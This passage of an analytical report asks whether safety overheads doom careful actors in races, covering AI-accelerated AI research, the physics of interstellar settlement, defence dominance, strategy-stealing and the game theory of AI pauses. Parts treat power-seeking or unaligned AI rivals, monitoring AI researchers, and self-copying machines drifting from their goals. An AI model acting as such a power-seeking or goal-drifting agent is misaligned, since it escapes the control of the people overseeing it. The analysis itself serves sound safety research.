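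The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Performance may also improve faster on tasks with clear answers than on messier work.

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If these forecasts are right, a lead of a few months would be much more valuable. At double the old pace, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag equals about six months of progress at the old pace.

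But a one-off doubling of the pace doesn't show that p is above 1. That would require each improvement to keep raising the percentage growth rate, even as research problems get harder and chips remain scarce. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence for continued feedback, but it covers very few doublings.

The 1.7 figure also roughly indicates which safety measures could slow growth substantially. If checks on a company's AI researchers removed 5% of the extra progress that AI provides, its pace would fall from 1.7 to 1.665, or by 2%. If the company stopped using AI for research, its pace would fall by 41%. Monitoring AI researchers could therefore be a small overhead compared with giving them up while rivals kept using them.

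## Settling space near the speed of light

Unlike the AI market, space has a frontier, and the speed of light limits how much faster one competitor can be than another. Near that limit, a probe with 5% less energy is only about 0.3% slower. Even so, a careful group could lose every distant star to a slightly richer rival if both leave the same place at the same time and can watch each other's launches. The careful group does much better if it can hide its plans, if it starts elsewhere, or if both sides reach the highest speed their probes can survive.

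The worked examples and tables here are this report's calculations, except for figures that a named source gives.

### The richer group arrives first

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) considers two groups from one civilisation that both want as much of the universe as possible. Their technology is as good as physics allows. They can turn matter entirely into energy and build probes that copy themselves from local material on arrival.

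The simplest case supports the worry that small overheads lose races. If each group knows what the other is doing, the one with more resources sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations and uses its surplus to make them faster, so it arrives first everywhere. A 5% surplus is as decisive as a tenfold one, because the second group to arrive gets nothing.

This result depends on the richer group seeing its rival's plans. Suppose a careful group has 95% of its rival's resources, and the rival spreads its own evenly over a million targets. If the careful group secretly gives up on 100,000 targets, it can spend 5.6% more than the rival on each of the other 900,000 and win them all. If the rival found out, it could concentrate its resources in the same way and win the targets the careful group most wanted, though it would have to neglect some others at first. Sandberg therefore expects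 secrecy and randomised plans to matter a lot. A group whose values required it to be open about its launches could not use this strategy.

### Why extra energy adds little speed

A probe of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) is the Lorentz factor. At 87% of light speed, γ is about 2, so the kinetic energy is about equal to the energy in the probe's own mass. The energy grows without limit as the speed approaches c.

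If a safety overhead removes a small fraction ε of a probe's energy, the fraction of speed it loses is roughly

ε/(γ(γ + 1))

At low speeds γ is close to 1, so the probe's speed falls by half of ε, much as a pulled front slows by half the growth penalty. The loss shrinks quickly as γ rises.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Lorentz factor | Speed lost with 5% less energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
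| 10% | 1.005 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.1% |
| 80% | 1.67 | 1.2% |
| 96.3% | 3.7 | 0.3% |
| 99% | 7.1 | 0.09% |

The figure of 3.7 comes from Sandberg's plan for sending probes throughout a sphere so that they all arrive together, with those bound for the edge travelling at almost light speed. The group puts 27% of its resources into the probes and 73% into the energy to launch them. If a 5% overhead applied to the group's total resources and the group kept the same number of probes, the whole cut would fall on the launch energy. A probe with a Lorentz factor of 3.7 would then lose about 0.4% of its speed, slightly more than the table shows.

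A smaller speed difference makes a head start last longer. If the careful group's probes have 5% less energy than a rival's but leave a year earlier, they stay ahead for about 4 light-years when the rival travels at 10% of light speed, and for about 315 light-years when it travels at 96.3%. Beyond those distances, the rival arrives first.

The speed of light also limits what Carlsmith's power-seeking rival could gain by burning a galaxy to travel 1% faster. Going from 80% of light speed to 80.8% takes about 5% more energy per probe, and going 1% faster than 96.3% takes about 22% more. Above about 99% of light speed, a probe cannot go another 1% faster.

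### Dust, heat and brakes

Probes may have to stop accelerating well before they run out of energy. A dust grain can destroy a fast probe, though heavier probes can survive larger impacts. Sandberg's formula assumes that a probe survives if the impact energy is less than the energy holding its material together. For a probe as strong as diamond that hits a 2.5-microgram grain, the highest safe speed is 13% of light speed if the probe weighs 30 grams and 91% if it weighs 5 kilograms. This limit is very uncertain because grains that large may be too rare to matter.

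Gas between the stars also heats the probe. At a Lorentz factor of 3, it delivers 150 kilowatts per square metre, roughly 110 times the power of sunlight at Earth. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor of about 12. A metre-long rod with a front of one square centimetre could reach 96 before getting that hot, because it meets less gas for its surface area.

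The probe also has to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated in *Eternity in six hours* that a probe carrying a 30-gram self-copying machine and braking with fusion rockets must weigh 20 kilograms at launch to stop from 50% of light speed, 13.6 tonnes from 80% and more than a billion tonnes from 99%. With antimatter rockets, 3.2 kilograms is enough even from 99%. A poor rocket makes very high speeds impractical, but it also means that small differences in the machine's mass hardly change the speed from which the probe can brake. If safeguards made the machine 5% heavier and the launch mass stayed the same, the fusion probe could brake from a speed only 0.2% lower than 80% of light speed.

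Once both groups reach the limit, neither can win by going faster. A richer group can still send more probes in the hope that one gets through, or settle the safe targets itself and push the poorer group towards riskier ones. If each group sends several probes to every target and every probe has the same chance of being first, a careful group that sends 95 for every 100 from its rival wins 49% of the targets. That is about one percentage point less than an even split, whereas the same 5% handicap made it lose everything in the simplest case.

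Sandberg's figures suggest that a group could reach the limit without using much of what it settles. The volume it must harvest is proportional to the energy needed, so the radius grows only with the cube root of that energy. Even a Lorentz factor of 100 million, far above the other limits, requires a harvesting radius only 464 times that needed for a factor of 2. This helps careful groups that have less energy, but not one whose rules require it to fly below the limit.

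### How long it is worth waiting

A group that expects its technology to improve may do better to leave late. If its current probes travel at v1 and waiting d years would let it launch at a higher speed v2, the later probes reach a target at distance L sooner if

L(1/v1 − 1/v2) > d

A one-year delay is worthwhile on a journey of a billion light-years if it raises the speed by about one part in a billion. Over 10 light-years, the delay would have to raise the speed much more, for example from 90% to almost 99% of light speed.

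A careful group could spend a thousand years testing its probes before a billion-light-year flight and still arrive first if the work made them one part in a million faster. But if its rival had already reached the top speed, the group could never make up the delay. Flying 0.3% slower for the whole distance would delay arrival by about three million years, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

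A civilization without a rival loses almost nothing by waiting. Light leaving today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 15 billion light-years away. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light-year, so waiting a million years loses about 0.02% of the reachable volume.

Sandberg suggests that rational competitors might all wait until their technology stops improving. The richer group would then win, which gives the poorer one a reason to leave early and in secret.

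### Gathering resources on the way

A poorer group can also overtake a richer one by settling nearby stars first. In Sandberg's example, two groups share one solar system's resources and race to a destination 200 light-years away. The first has 80% of the resources and flies straight there at 83% of light speed, which takes 240 years. The second has only enough energy to reach 55% of light speed, so a direct flight would take 361 years. If it gathers resources from its surroundings before launching, it can arrive after 214 years. It loses if it gathers for less than 7 years or more than 40.

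This example leaves out the time needed to turn a new star system into a launch site, which Sandberg and Armstrong estimated at about 40 years in earlier work. Adding 40 years to the second group's journey would make it 14 years late. The same delay would hardly matter over two million light-years.

The first group made an obvious mistake by not settling the nearby stars too. If both groups gather resources, an overhead on local expansion matters again, because the volume a group collects from grows with the cube of its speed. A group that spreads 5% more slowly collects 14% less in the same time. But near the speed of light, extra energy adds so little speed that even a 14% shortfall may barely slow the final dash.

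### Many short hops or a few long ones

The distance probes travel between stops determines which safety overheads matter. The next table compares safeguards that make each stop 5% longer with ones that leave each probe 5% less energy. It assumes that probes fly at 96.3% of light speed and take 40 years to settle a star system before launching more probes.

| Length of each hop | Average speed, as a share of light speed | Slowdown from 5% longer stops | Slowdown from 5% less energy |
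| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 light-years | 20% | 3.8% | 0.06% |
| 100 light-years | 70% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 light-years | 93% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 2.5 million light-years | 96.3% | 0.0001% | 0.3% |

The last row shows roughly the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. A group could spend a thousand extra years there checking its machines before the next flight and lose only 0.04% of its average speed. A group hopping between neighbouring stars would fall far behind if it spent that long at each stop.

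Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* models colonization as a long series of hops. In the model, an average of only one of the seeds a leading colony launches survives to found another colony. If more survived, some colonists could give up some of that growth to move faster, and their descendants would become the new leaders. Selection therefore pushes colonies to put their resources into sending more seeds and tougher ones. When the risk per light-year is constant, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth only as much as a million that can survive twice as much danger.

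Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the farthest galaxies are about as easy to reach as the nearest, because a coasting probe only needs more time. They estimate that two or three generations of probes could settle every reachable star, which would leave the selection that Hanson fears very few generations in which to act. Suppose a careless type leaves 5% more successful colonies per generation than a careful one. Its numbers relative to the careful type would rise by only 16% over three generations, but by a factor of 10^212 over the 10,000 generations needed to cross the Milky Way in 10-light-year hops.

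Hanson's colonists can choose how far to fly, so the disagreement depends largely on how dangerous long flights are. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that 40 small probes per galaxy would be enough at 99% of light speed, and they assume two per galaxy at 50% or 80%. If that is right, colonists would make long flights even by Hanson's own logic, because those who stop every 10 light-years fall behind those who fly past. His many short hops become more realistic if long flights are much more dangerous than these figures imply.

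Their estimate also makes it less likely that a race would consume the stars. About six hours of the Sun's output could launch fusion-powered probes towards every galaxy within reach at 80% of light speed, if each probe carried a 30-gram machine. Launching 500-tonne machines instead would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still trivial compared with what even one galaxy produces. Sandberg concludes that rational settlers would use up large amounts of resources only to overcome very dangerous flights or to gamble on more probes at the speed limit. But he warns that conflict, or incentives to use resources early, could cause enormous waste.

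Even in Hanson's model, the first wave leaves many resources behind. Its colonists want only resources that support rapid growth, so he compares the wave to a wildfire that takes the easy kindling and leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". A slower wave with other values could use the rest. At 79% of the first wave's speed, it would reach half the volume that the first wave reaches.

### How much of the universe a given speed reaches

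The expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach of slow probes and slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far probes could get after a single launch. Sandberg later considered probes that stop to accelerate again, which in the ideal case keeps their speed constant. The two right-hand columns compare the volumes reached in each case with the volume light could reach.

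| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Distance reached with one launch (billion light-years) | Galaxies reached with one launch | Volume with one launch | Volume at constant speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 2% | 13% |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 12% | 51% |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 65% | 97% |

A group that can never exceed half the speed of light loses most of the universe, even without a rival. Stopping to refuel makes up for much of that loss. With a stop every billion years, probes launched at 50% of light speed get almost as far as probes launched once at 80%.

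Small overheads reduce the reachable volume much less than the table might suggest. If a probe that would launch at a Lorentz factor of 3.7 gets 5% less energy, it starts 0.3% slower. With a single launch, it reaches a volume about 3.4% smaller, because the expansion of the universe gradually reduces its momentum. With constant re-acceleration, the loss is only 0.9%. So a careful civilisation with no rivals loses at most a few percent of its volume to such an overhead.

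The outcome also depends heavily on where each civilisation starts. Suppose the careful civilisation and its rival begin at the same time in galaxies a billion light-years apart, and the rival is 0.3% faster. The careful one settles 49.9% of the line between them and almost half of all the space they can both reach. The enclosure described earlier depends on fronts that can't cross occupied land, whereas probes can fly through the gaps between settled stars. The careful civilisation loses nearly everything to such a small speed difference only if it starts from almost the same place as its rival.

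A head start can make a lead permanent. Sandberg notes that a group can escape even a faster rival if it settles galaxies that the rival can no longer reach. This is one reason any agreement between the groups would have to be in place before they left.

### Whether the first arrival can keep what it claims

The calculations above assume that no replacement wave follows. Sandberg justifies this by arguing that owners who couldn't hold off an invader could turn their matter into energy and let it disperse, leaving the invader with less than it had used in the attack. An invader that wanted resources would therefore have no reason to come.

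This threat seems weaker coming from a careful civilisation. If its star systems contain billions of people, destroying them would be far worse for it than surrendering, so a rival might not believe the threat. Sandberg also makes an exception for invaders with goals other than resources. A rival that only wanted the careful civilisation gone might be happy to see it destroy itself.

Millidge (2025) makes a more detailed case for defence dominance, meaning that holding territory requires far fewer resources than capturing it. He considers three kinds of weapon in a war between two equally matched civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda.

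Lasers powered by the stars of a whole galaxy could deliver 10^35 watts to a small area, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond (Millidge says ten microseconds, which doesn't match his own figures). The beam would arrive without warning, but the information used to aim it would be five million years old by the time it hit. The attackers could destroy planets and anything else in a predictable orbit around a star, but would mostly miss small habitats that changed course at random.

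Projectiles can steer towards moving targets, but at 90% of light speed they arrive almost 280,000 years after the light from their launch, so the defenders may see them coming. Defenders only need to blind each projectile and push it slightly off course, which takes much less energy than launching it. Invasion ships are even worse for the attacker because they must carry fuel to slow down, their exhaust points towards the enemy, and they arrive millions of light-years from their own industry.

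Millidge, who says he is not a physicist, concludes that a prepared civilisation is very hard to remove from its galaxy. Wiblin, who presented the argument in a 2026 video, infers that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. If so, who holds what afterwards depends largely on what happens during the few million years of settlement.

But in Millidge's account, defenders get this protection only by giving up dense computing centres and efficient power stations around stars and scattering into mobile habitats, which slows their thinking and wastes some energy. A civilisation that hasn't scattered is extremely vulnerable. He also thinks the defenders' advantage is much smaller between neighbouring stars, where aiming information is only years or centuries old. Early arrival therefore gives the least security on short hops, where a longer stop hurts most.

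Carlsmith doubts that anyone can be sure about any of this. People often tell him they are confident that space warfare favours the defender, which surprises him. If they are wrong, careful civilisations could also face an arms race with a power-seeking rival, which would not agree to limit its weapons, just as it would not agree to stop burning galaxies. Millidge argues that an attacker would lose more than it gained from conquest, but this assumes that the attacker wants to use what it captures.

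Defensive advantages have also disappeared before. The essayist Gwern points out that defence was stronger than attack in the First World War, but the only defence against nuclear bombs is to dig as deep as possible. Nobody can rule out a similar change in the technology of a civilisation millions of years older than ours.

A reply to Carlsmith's talk puts the chance of defence dominance in most respects at about 80%, and concludes that letting power-seeking rivals compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. That figure makes sense if the rivals take everything when attack is easier and nothing when defence is easier. The second assumption is doubtful, because defence dominance also protects whatever the rivals reach first. If they reached half of the territory first, they would keep that half in the 80% of cases where defence is easier and take everything in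 the other 20%, so the expected loss would be 60%.

The reply's 20% is more plausible if power-seeking rivals start late or far away, since a careful civilisation would then have settled most of its territory before they arrived. According to another comment under the talk, a race to launch probes might disadvantage people who want to reflect first. Strong defences would make the results of that race harder to undo.

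## Postponing the cost or limiting the race by agreement

A competitor that wants to fill galaxies with happy people can wait until the race is over to create them. If it expands exactly as its rivals do until then, most of its overhead won't slow its expansion. Some safeguards can't wait, especially the checks that keep its machines from abandoning the postponed goal. Competitors can also agree to slow down together, which can work if they would all prefer a slower race, but not against a rival that wants expansion for its own sake.

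Unless a named source gives them, the worked examples here are this report's calculations.

### Expanding first

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argued for postponement in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin colonising space at about the same time. One wants to create rich, happy lives, and the other only wants to expand as fast as possible. He argued that the first would be almost exactly as competitive, because it could travel at nearly the maximum speed until it reached the most distant accessible galaxies and only then start creating the lives it cares about.

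Its probes need to carry only one extra thing, the instruction to do this. A self-copying probe already needs an enormous store of astronomical and technical data, and Shulman guessed that the instruction might add a billionth to it. Because data is a small part of a probe's mass, the instruction might slow the probe by only a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, the happier civilisation would then fall behind by about four days' travel. The instruction could simply be to obey messages that arrive later.

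Hanson replied that the plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another reader asked why anyone would add the instruction, since the builder gains nothing from it. Shulman thought that the first launches would require mobilising huge resources, and that it would be hard to get people to support replicators with no further purpose.

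His numbers are guesses, and they matter a lot when rivals start close together. Suppose two civilisations start 10 light-years apart, travel at a constant speed close to that of light, and can fly past each other's stars. If the careful one is slower by a trillionth, it still gets almost exactly half of the reachable universe, but if it is slower by a billionth, it gets about 4%. If their speeds are equal but the careful one launches late, it gets 45% after a one-year delay, 25% after five years, and nothing after ten. So postponement works for neighbours only if they postpone nearly all of their overhead.

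Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the same idea to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources, such as money or computing power, that the holder can later use for any purpose. The name comes from a mathematical argument that in some symmetrical games the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead. Nobody has proved anything similar for AI, and Christiano offers the idea as an assumption for the sake of argument.

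In the discussion under the essay, Wei Dai objected that people can't copy a plan too subtle for them to understand, and that an AI that respects its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. Christiano answered that the owner can give a very broad order, such as "make money and keep me in control of it", and leave the method to the AI. That seems right if the AI is trustworthy. Christiano still worries that some people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

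Copying can also fail when both sides have the same options but one fears disaster more. One critic of the assumption illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns with a button. Pressing it gives the player a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both sides. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. The careful player goes first and values its own victory at 3, its rival's at 2 and destruction at 0. The rival values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0, so it will press if the careful player passes. The careful player can expect 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders.

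### Which safeguards can wait

Carlsmith's 2025 talk lists other ways in which the assumption can fail. Postponement helps with some of them.

Postponing the cost doesn't help with rules against certain acts. A party that refuses to lie or steal can't set that rule aside until the race is over without breaking it. How much this matters depends on the rival. Carlsmith admits that he gets to choose the rival that makes good values look weakest, and that a rival with bad values might have restrictive rules too.

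Harm done by the competitive strategy also can't be postponed. The most efficient political system might exploit its workers, for example, or the probes might suffer. Shulman answered the second worry by arguing that probes are mostly engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation, so any suffering would be small compared with the happiness created later. This might satisfy someone who weighs total happiness against total suffering, but not someone who thinks it is wrong to exploit anyone for a later benefit.

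A civilisation can postpone some of the burden of protecting frail humans by keeping them at home and sending out only machines, but the people at home still need defending.

A civilisation can do most of its reflection after launch. If it launches a probe at 96.3% of light speed, spends a year thinking about what the probe should do on arrival, and then radios instructions, the message will catch up with the probe about 26 years later. After a thousand years of thought, the message would take about 26,000 years, a small fraction of a billion-year journey. However, the civilisation must decide before launch whether to launch at all and whether its strategy is acceptable. Carlsmith points out that a less reflective rival may never consider these questions.

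The overhead of preventing value drift is the hardest to avoid. A later message can correct a probe only if the probe still obeys messages, so the civilisation has to check for value drift before the probe leaves and again before it builds successors. A rival that doesn't care what its successors want can skip these checks.

Suppose a population of machines doubles every 50 weeks, and checking each new generation adds a week. The growth rate falls by only 2%, but the loss compounds. If two sides started equal and only one ran the checks, that side would fall from half of the total to 35% over the 44 doublings between humanity's power use and the Sun's output. If it instead waited until after the race and devoted 2% of its resources to its values, it would lose only that 2%. Engineers could avoid most of the week-long checks by testing each design once and relying on checksums after that.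 New designs would still need testing, so the overhead is largest when technology is changing quickly.

### Burning galaxies, with and without an agreement

Carlsmith separates wasteful races that nobody wants from conflicts with rivals that like the waste. A toy model from a discussion of strategy stealing helps show the difference. Two sides each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one. Each chooses how much of its half to burn, and its share of the new galaxy equals its share of the total burned.

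If both sides want resources for their own purposes, each burns half of what it owns and they split the new galaxy evenly, so each ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to burn nothing and split the new galaxy, each would have a whole galaxy. The last two rows of the table extend the model to a rival that burns everything it has, like the one in Carlsmith's 1% example.

| Situation | Share of its old territory the careful side burns | Share of the new galaxy it wins | Galaxies it holds at the end |
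| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both agree to burn nothing | 0% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Both race but want to keep resources | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Rival burns everything, careful side responds as well as it can | 41% | 29% | 0.59 |
| Rival burns everything, careful side copies it | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Copying the rival wins the most new territory but leaves the careful side worst off, because it has burned everything it already had.

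The model probably exaggerates the value of burning, because extra energy adds very little speed near the speed of light. If the shares depended instead on the tenth root of the amounts burned, a careful side facing the same rival would burn only 5% of its territory and still win 43% of the new galaxy.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about races that nobody wants, because advanced civilisations should be better at making binding commitments. A rival that values the burning itself has no reason to stop, but it might still agree on a border. In the table's third row, the rival wins 71% of the new galaxy. If it cares only about territory, it should prefer a guaranteed 75%, and the careful side would keep 0.75 galaxies instead of 0.59. But the rival could break the agreement as soon as the careful side stopped competing, so somebody would have to enforce it.

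Otherwise, the careful side has to prevent such rivals from arising or from becoming powerful enough to pull far ahead. In *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview on the ForeCast podcast, Carlsmith says the difficulty of this depends on how often such values would appear by default. He is also uneasy about treating power-seekers as a single enemy. Many agents might value power partly for its own sake, and he wants bargains to include them wherever possible.

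### Could a pause in AI development hold?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to wait if the other waits and to race if the other races. (He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.)

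Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your rival is rushing, you have good reason to rush too. But if your rival is waiting, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. If you give extinction a value of zero, rushing then makes sense only if you think a world shaped by both countries would be less than 56% as good as one led by yours.

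*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out when a mutual pause is stable. Let W be how much better winning is than a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, and D how much worse a catastrophe is. If the other side has paused, building is a mistake when the chance of catastrophe exceeds

W/(W + D)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. That threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because nobody can lose to a rival that has stopped.

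But neither side can be certain that the other has paused. Suppose losing is as bad as winning is good, catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing, and each side is equally likely to win if both race. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a side should pause if it is at least 44% sure that its rival has paused. If the risk is 12%, it needs to be about 81% sure. Inspections therefore matter most when the danger is only just high enough to justify a pause.

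The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks any such agreement would be extremely unstable, because each side would be tempted to break it and would fear that the other was about to. This objection is serious if secret development is easy, but advanced AI currently depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which Carlsmith considers a significant source of leverage. Disagreement about the risk may be a bigger problem, because a government that thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will race regardless and may not even want a mutual pause.

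Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common view that coordination is incredibly hard. She points out that four of the people apparently caught up in the race themselves say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent companies from agreeing to the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic has raised as a possibility. A government could avoid this problem by requiring every company to slow down. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic rules of this kind than about international ones.

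A company can also slow down alone by using up its lead, but this buys only as much time as the lead lasts.

### Assadi's three conditions

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks what could stop competition from taking the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks the spread of farming is an early example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over it, and thousands of years later nearly everyone was a farmer.

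A world government could in principle prevent a repeat by banning practices that give their users an unwelcome advantage. It might form voluntarily or through conquest, perhaps after one country's economy suddenly outgrew the others. It would also have to last, and even a million years is only a tiny part of the time available.

Strong coordination could achieve the same result without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, moved one spot along each day, and enforced the system themselves.

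States find this harder, partly because they hide information and can't bind themselves to keep agreements. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. A 60–40 split would let both avoid fighting, but the stronger country might then use its new land to demand more. Assadi discusses deposits that a cheating country would forfeit, and robots that rivals build together to enforce a treaty. The robots would be hard to trust. In a 2015 contest, programmers tried to hide cheating code in software for nuclear inspections, and the winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead.

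The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which lets a group live as it likes without losing its territory. The sea protected hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in this way until ships could reach them. A careful competitor could combine this advantage with postponement by competing hard until its territory was secure and then acting on its values.

Assadi uses the three conditions to calculate a lower bound on the chance that competition decides the future. The bound is the chance that there is no world government, times the chance that there is also no strong coordination, times the chance that there is also no strong defensive advantage. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have failed, the bound is 12.5%. Getting the bound below 1% requires giving each condition a chance of roughly 78%.

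This calculation assumes that competition would decide the future if all three conditions failed, which is doubtful for small overheads. If two or three generations of probes can settle every reachable star, selection may not have enough time to change much, even with no government, agreement or defence to restrain it. But a world government might exist and still do nothing about competition, which would make the true chance higher than the bound.

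### The price of restraint

Limiting competition could do more damage than losing some competitions. Stopping power-seeking rivals might require limits on reproduction, new technology or space settlement. Carlsmith compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. Selection also happens inside every country, company and market. In the ForeCast interview, he says that ending all selection would take "a kind of fractal totalitarianism", though a civilisation might need to restrict only a few kinds.

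Tyranny could also last longer without competitors. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its people would have no better-run country to compare it with. Even a well-meaning world government might decay if nothing pressured it to perform.

A pause in AI development carries smaller versions of these risks. Carlsmith worries most that an international pause would concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or that democracies would restrain themselves and lose ground to authoritarian states. Progress might also build up during the pause and then arrive too quickly for society to adapt.

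Competition has produced much of what people value, but that isn't a good reason to let it continue without limits. Carlsmith imagines a medium-sized fish that evolved from a small one. The fish can be glad that evolution produced it and still want to stop evolution from producing a big fish that will eat it.

He also doubts that a world of power-seekers would be worthless, since they would have to be extremely intelligent to build good spaceships and might be conscious. But he thinks it could plausibly be so bad that we shouldn't take the chance, and he favours targeted limits that leave room for moral progress. A ban on creating systems that value only growth seems much less burdensome than general limits on competition. But it would still need monitoring wherever somebody could build such a system, so enforcing even this narrow rule could require broad surveillance.

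### Whether values and competition come apart

If postponement works well enough, agents with very different values could compete equally well. Competition would then no longer favor some values over others, so whatever values the main competitors held at that point might last indefinitely.

AI makes this more plausible because AI systems can copy their goals exactly, don't have to age or die, and could return to an earlier version if their goals drifted. Human societies can't do any of this, which is one reason their values change between generations.

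Sceptics reply that keeping values fixed limits an agent, because one that accepts any powerful successor can experiment more freely than one that insists on a successor with the same goals. Countries have often lost control of their colonies, yet some of those colonies became extremely influential. And the most powerful societies today aren't the ones that try hardest to keep their members' beliefs the same.

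Engineers might avoid this if they could keep an AI's goals in a separate component and upgrade everything else, but current AI systems have no such component. Even if they had one, leaving it unchanged wouldn't guarantee the same behaviour once the rest of the system represented the world differently.

Another hope is that very intelligent agents would discover what is truly good and act on it. Carlsmith doubts this would be enough, because selection could weaken the motivation to be good even in agents that knew what goodness was. Similarly, if being wrong about some part of mathematics made an agent more powerful, strong enough selection would eventually produce agents that got it wrong.

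One sceptic puts the chance that competition keeps shaping values indefinitely at more than 30%. The sceptic also speculates that fixed values are hardest to maintain near a new frontier, where fast copying is most advantageous and unfamiliar designs are hardest to check. If so, postponed values face the most pressure during the race they are supposed to survive. Their chance of surviving depends on the number of redesigns. If each redesign has a 1% chance of losing the postponed goal, a lineage has a 97% chance of keeping it through three redesigns, a 37% chance through a hundred, and almost none through ten thousand.
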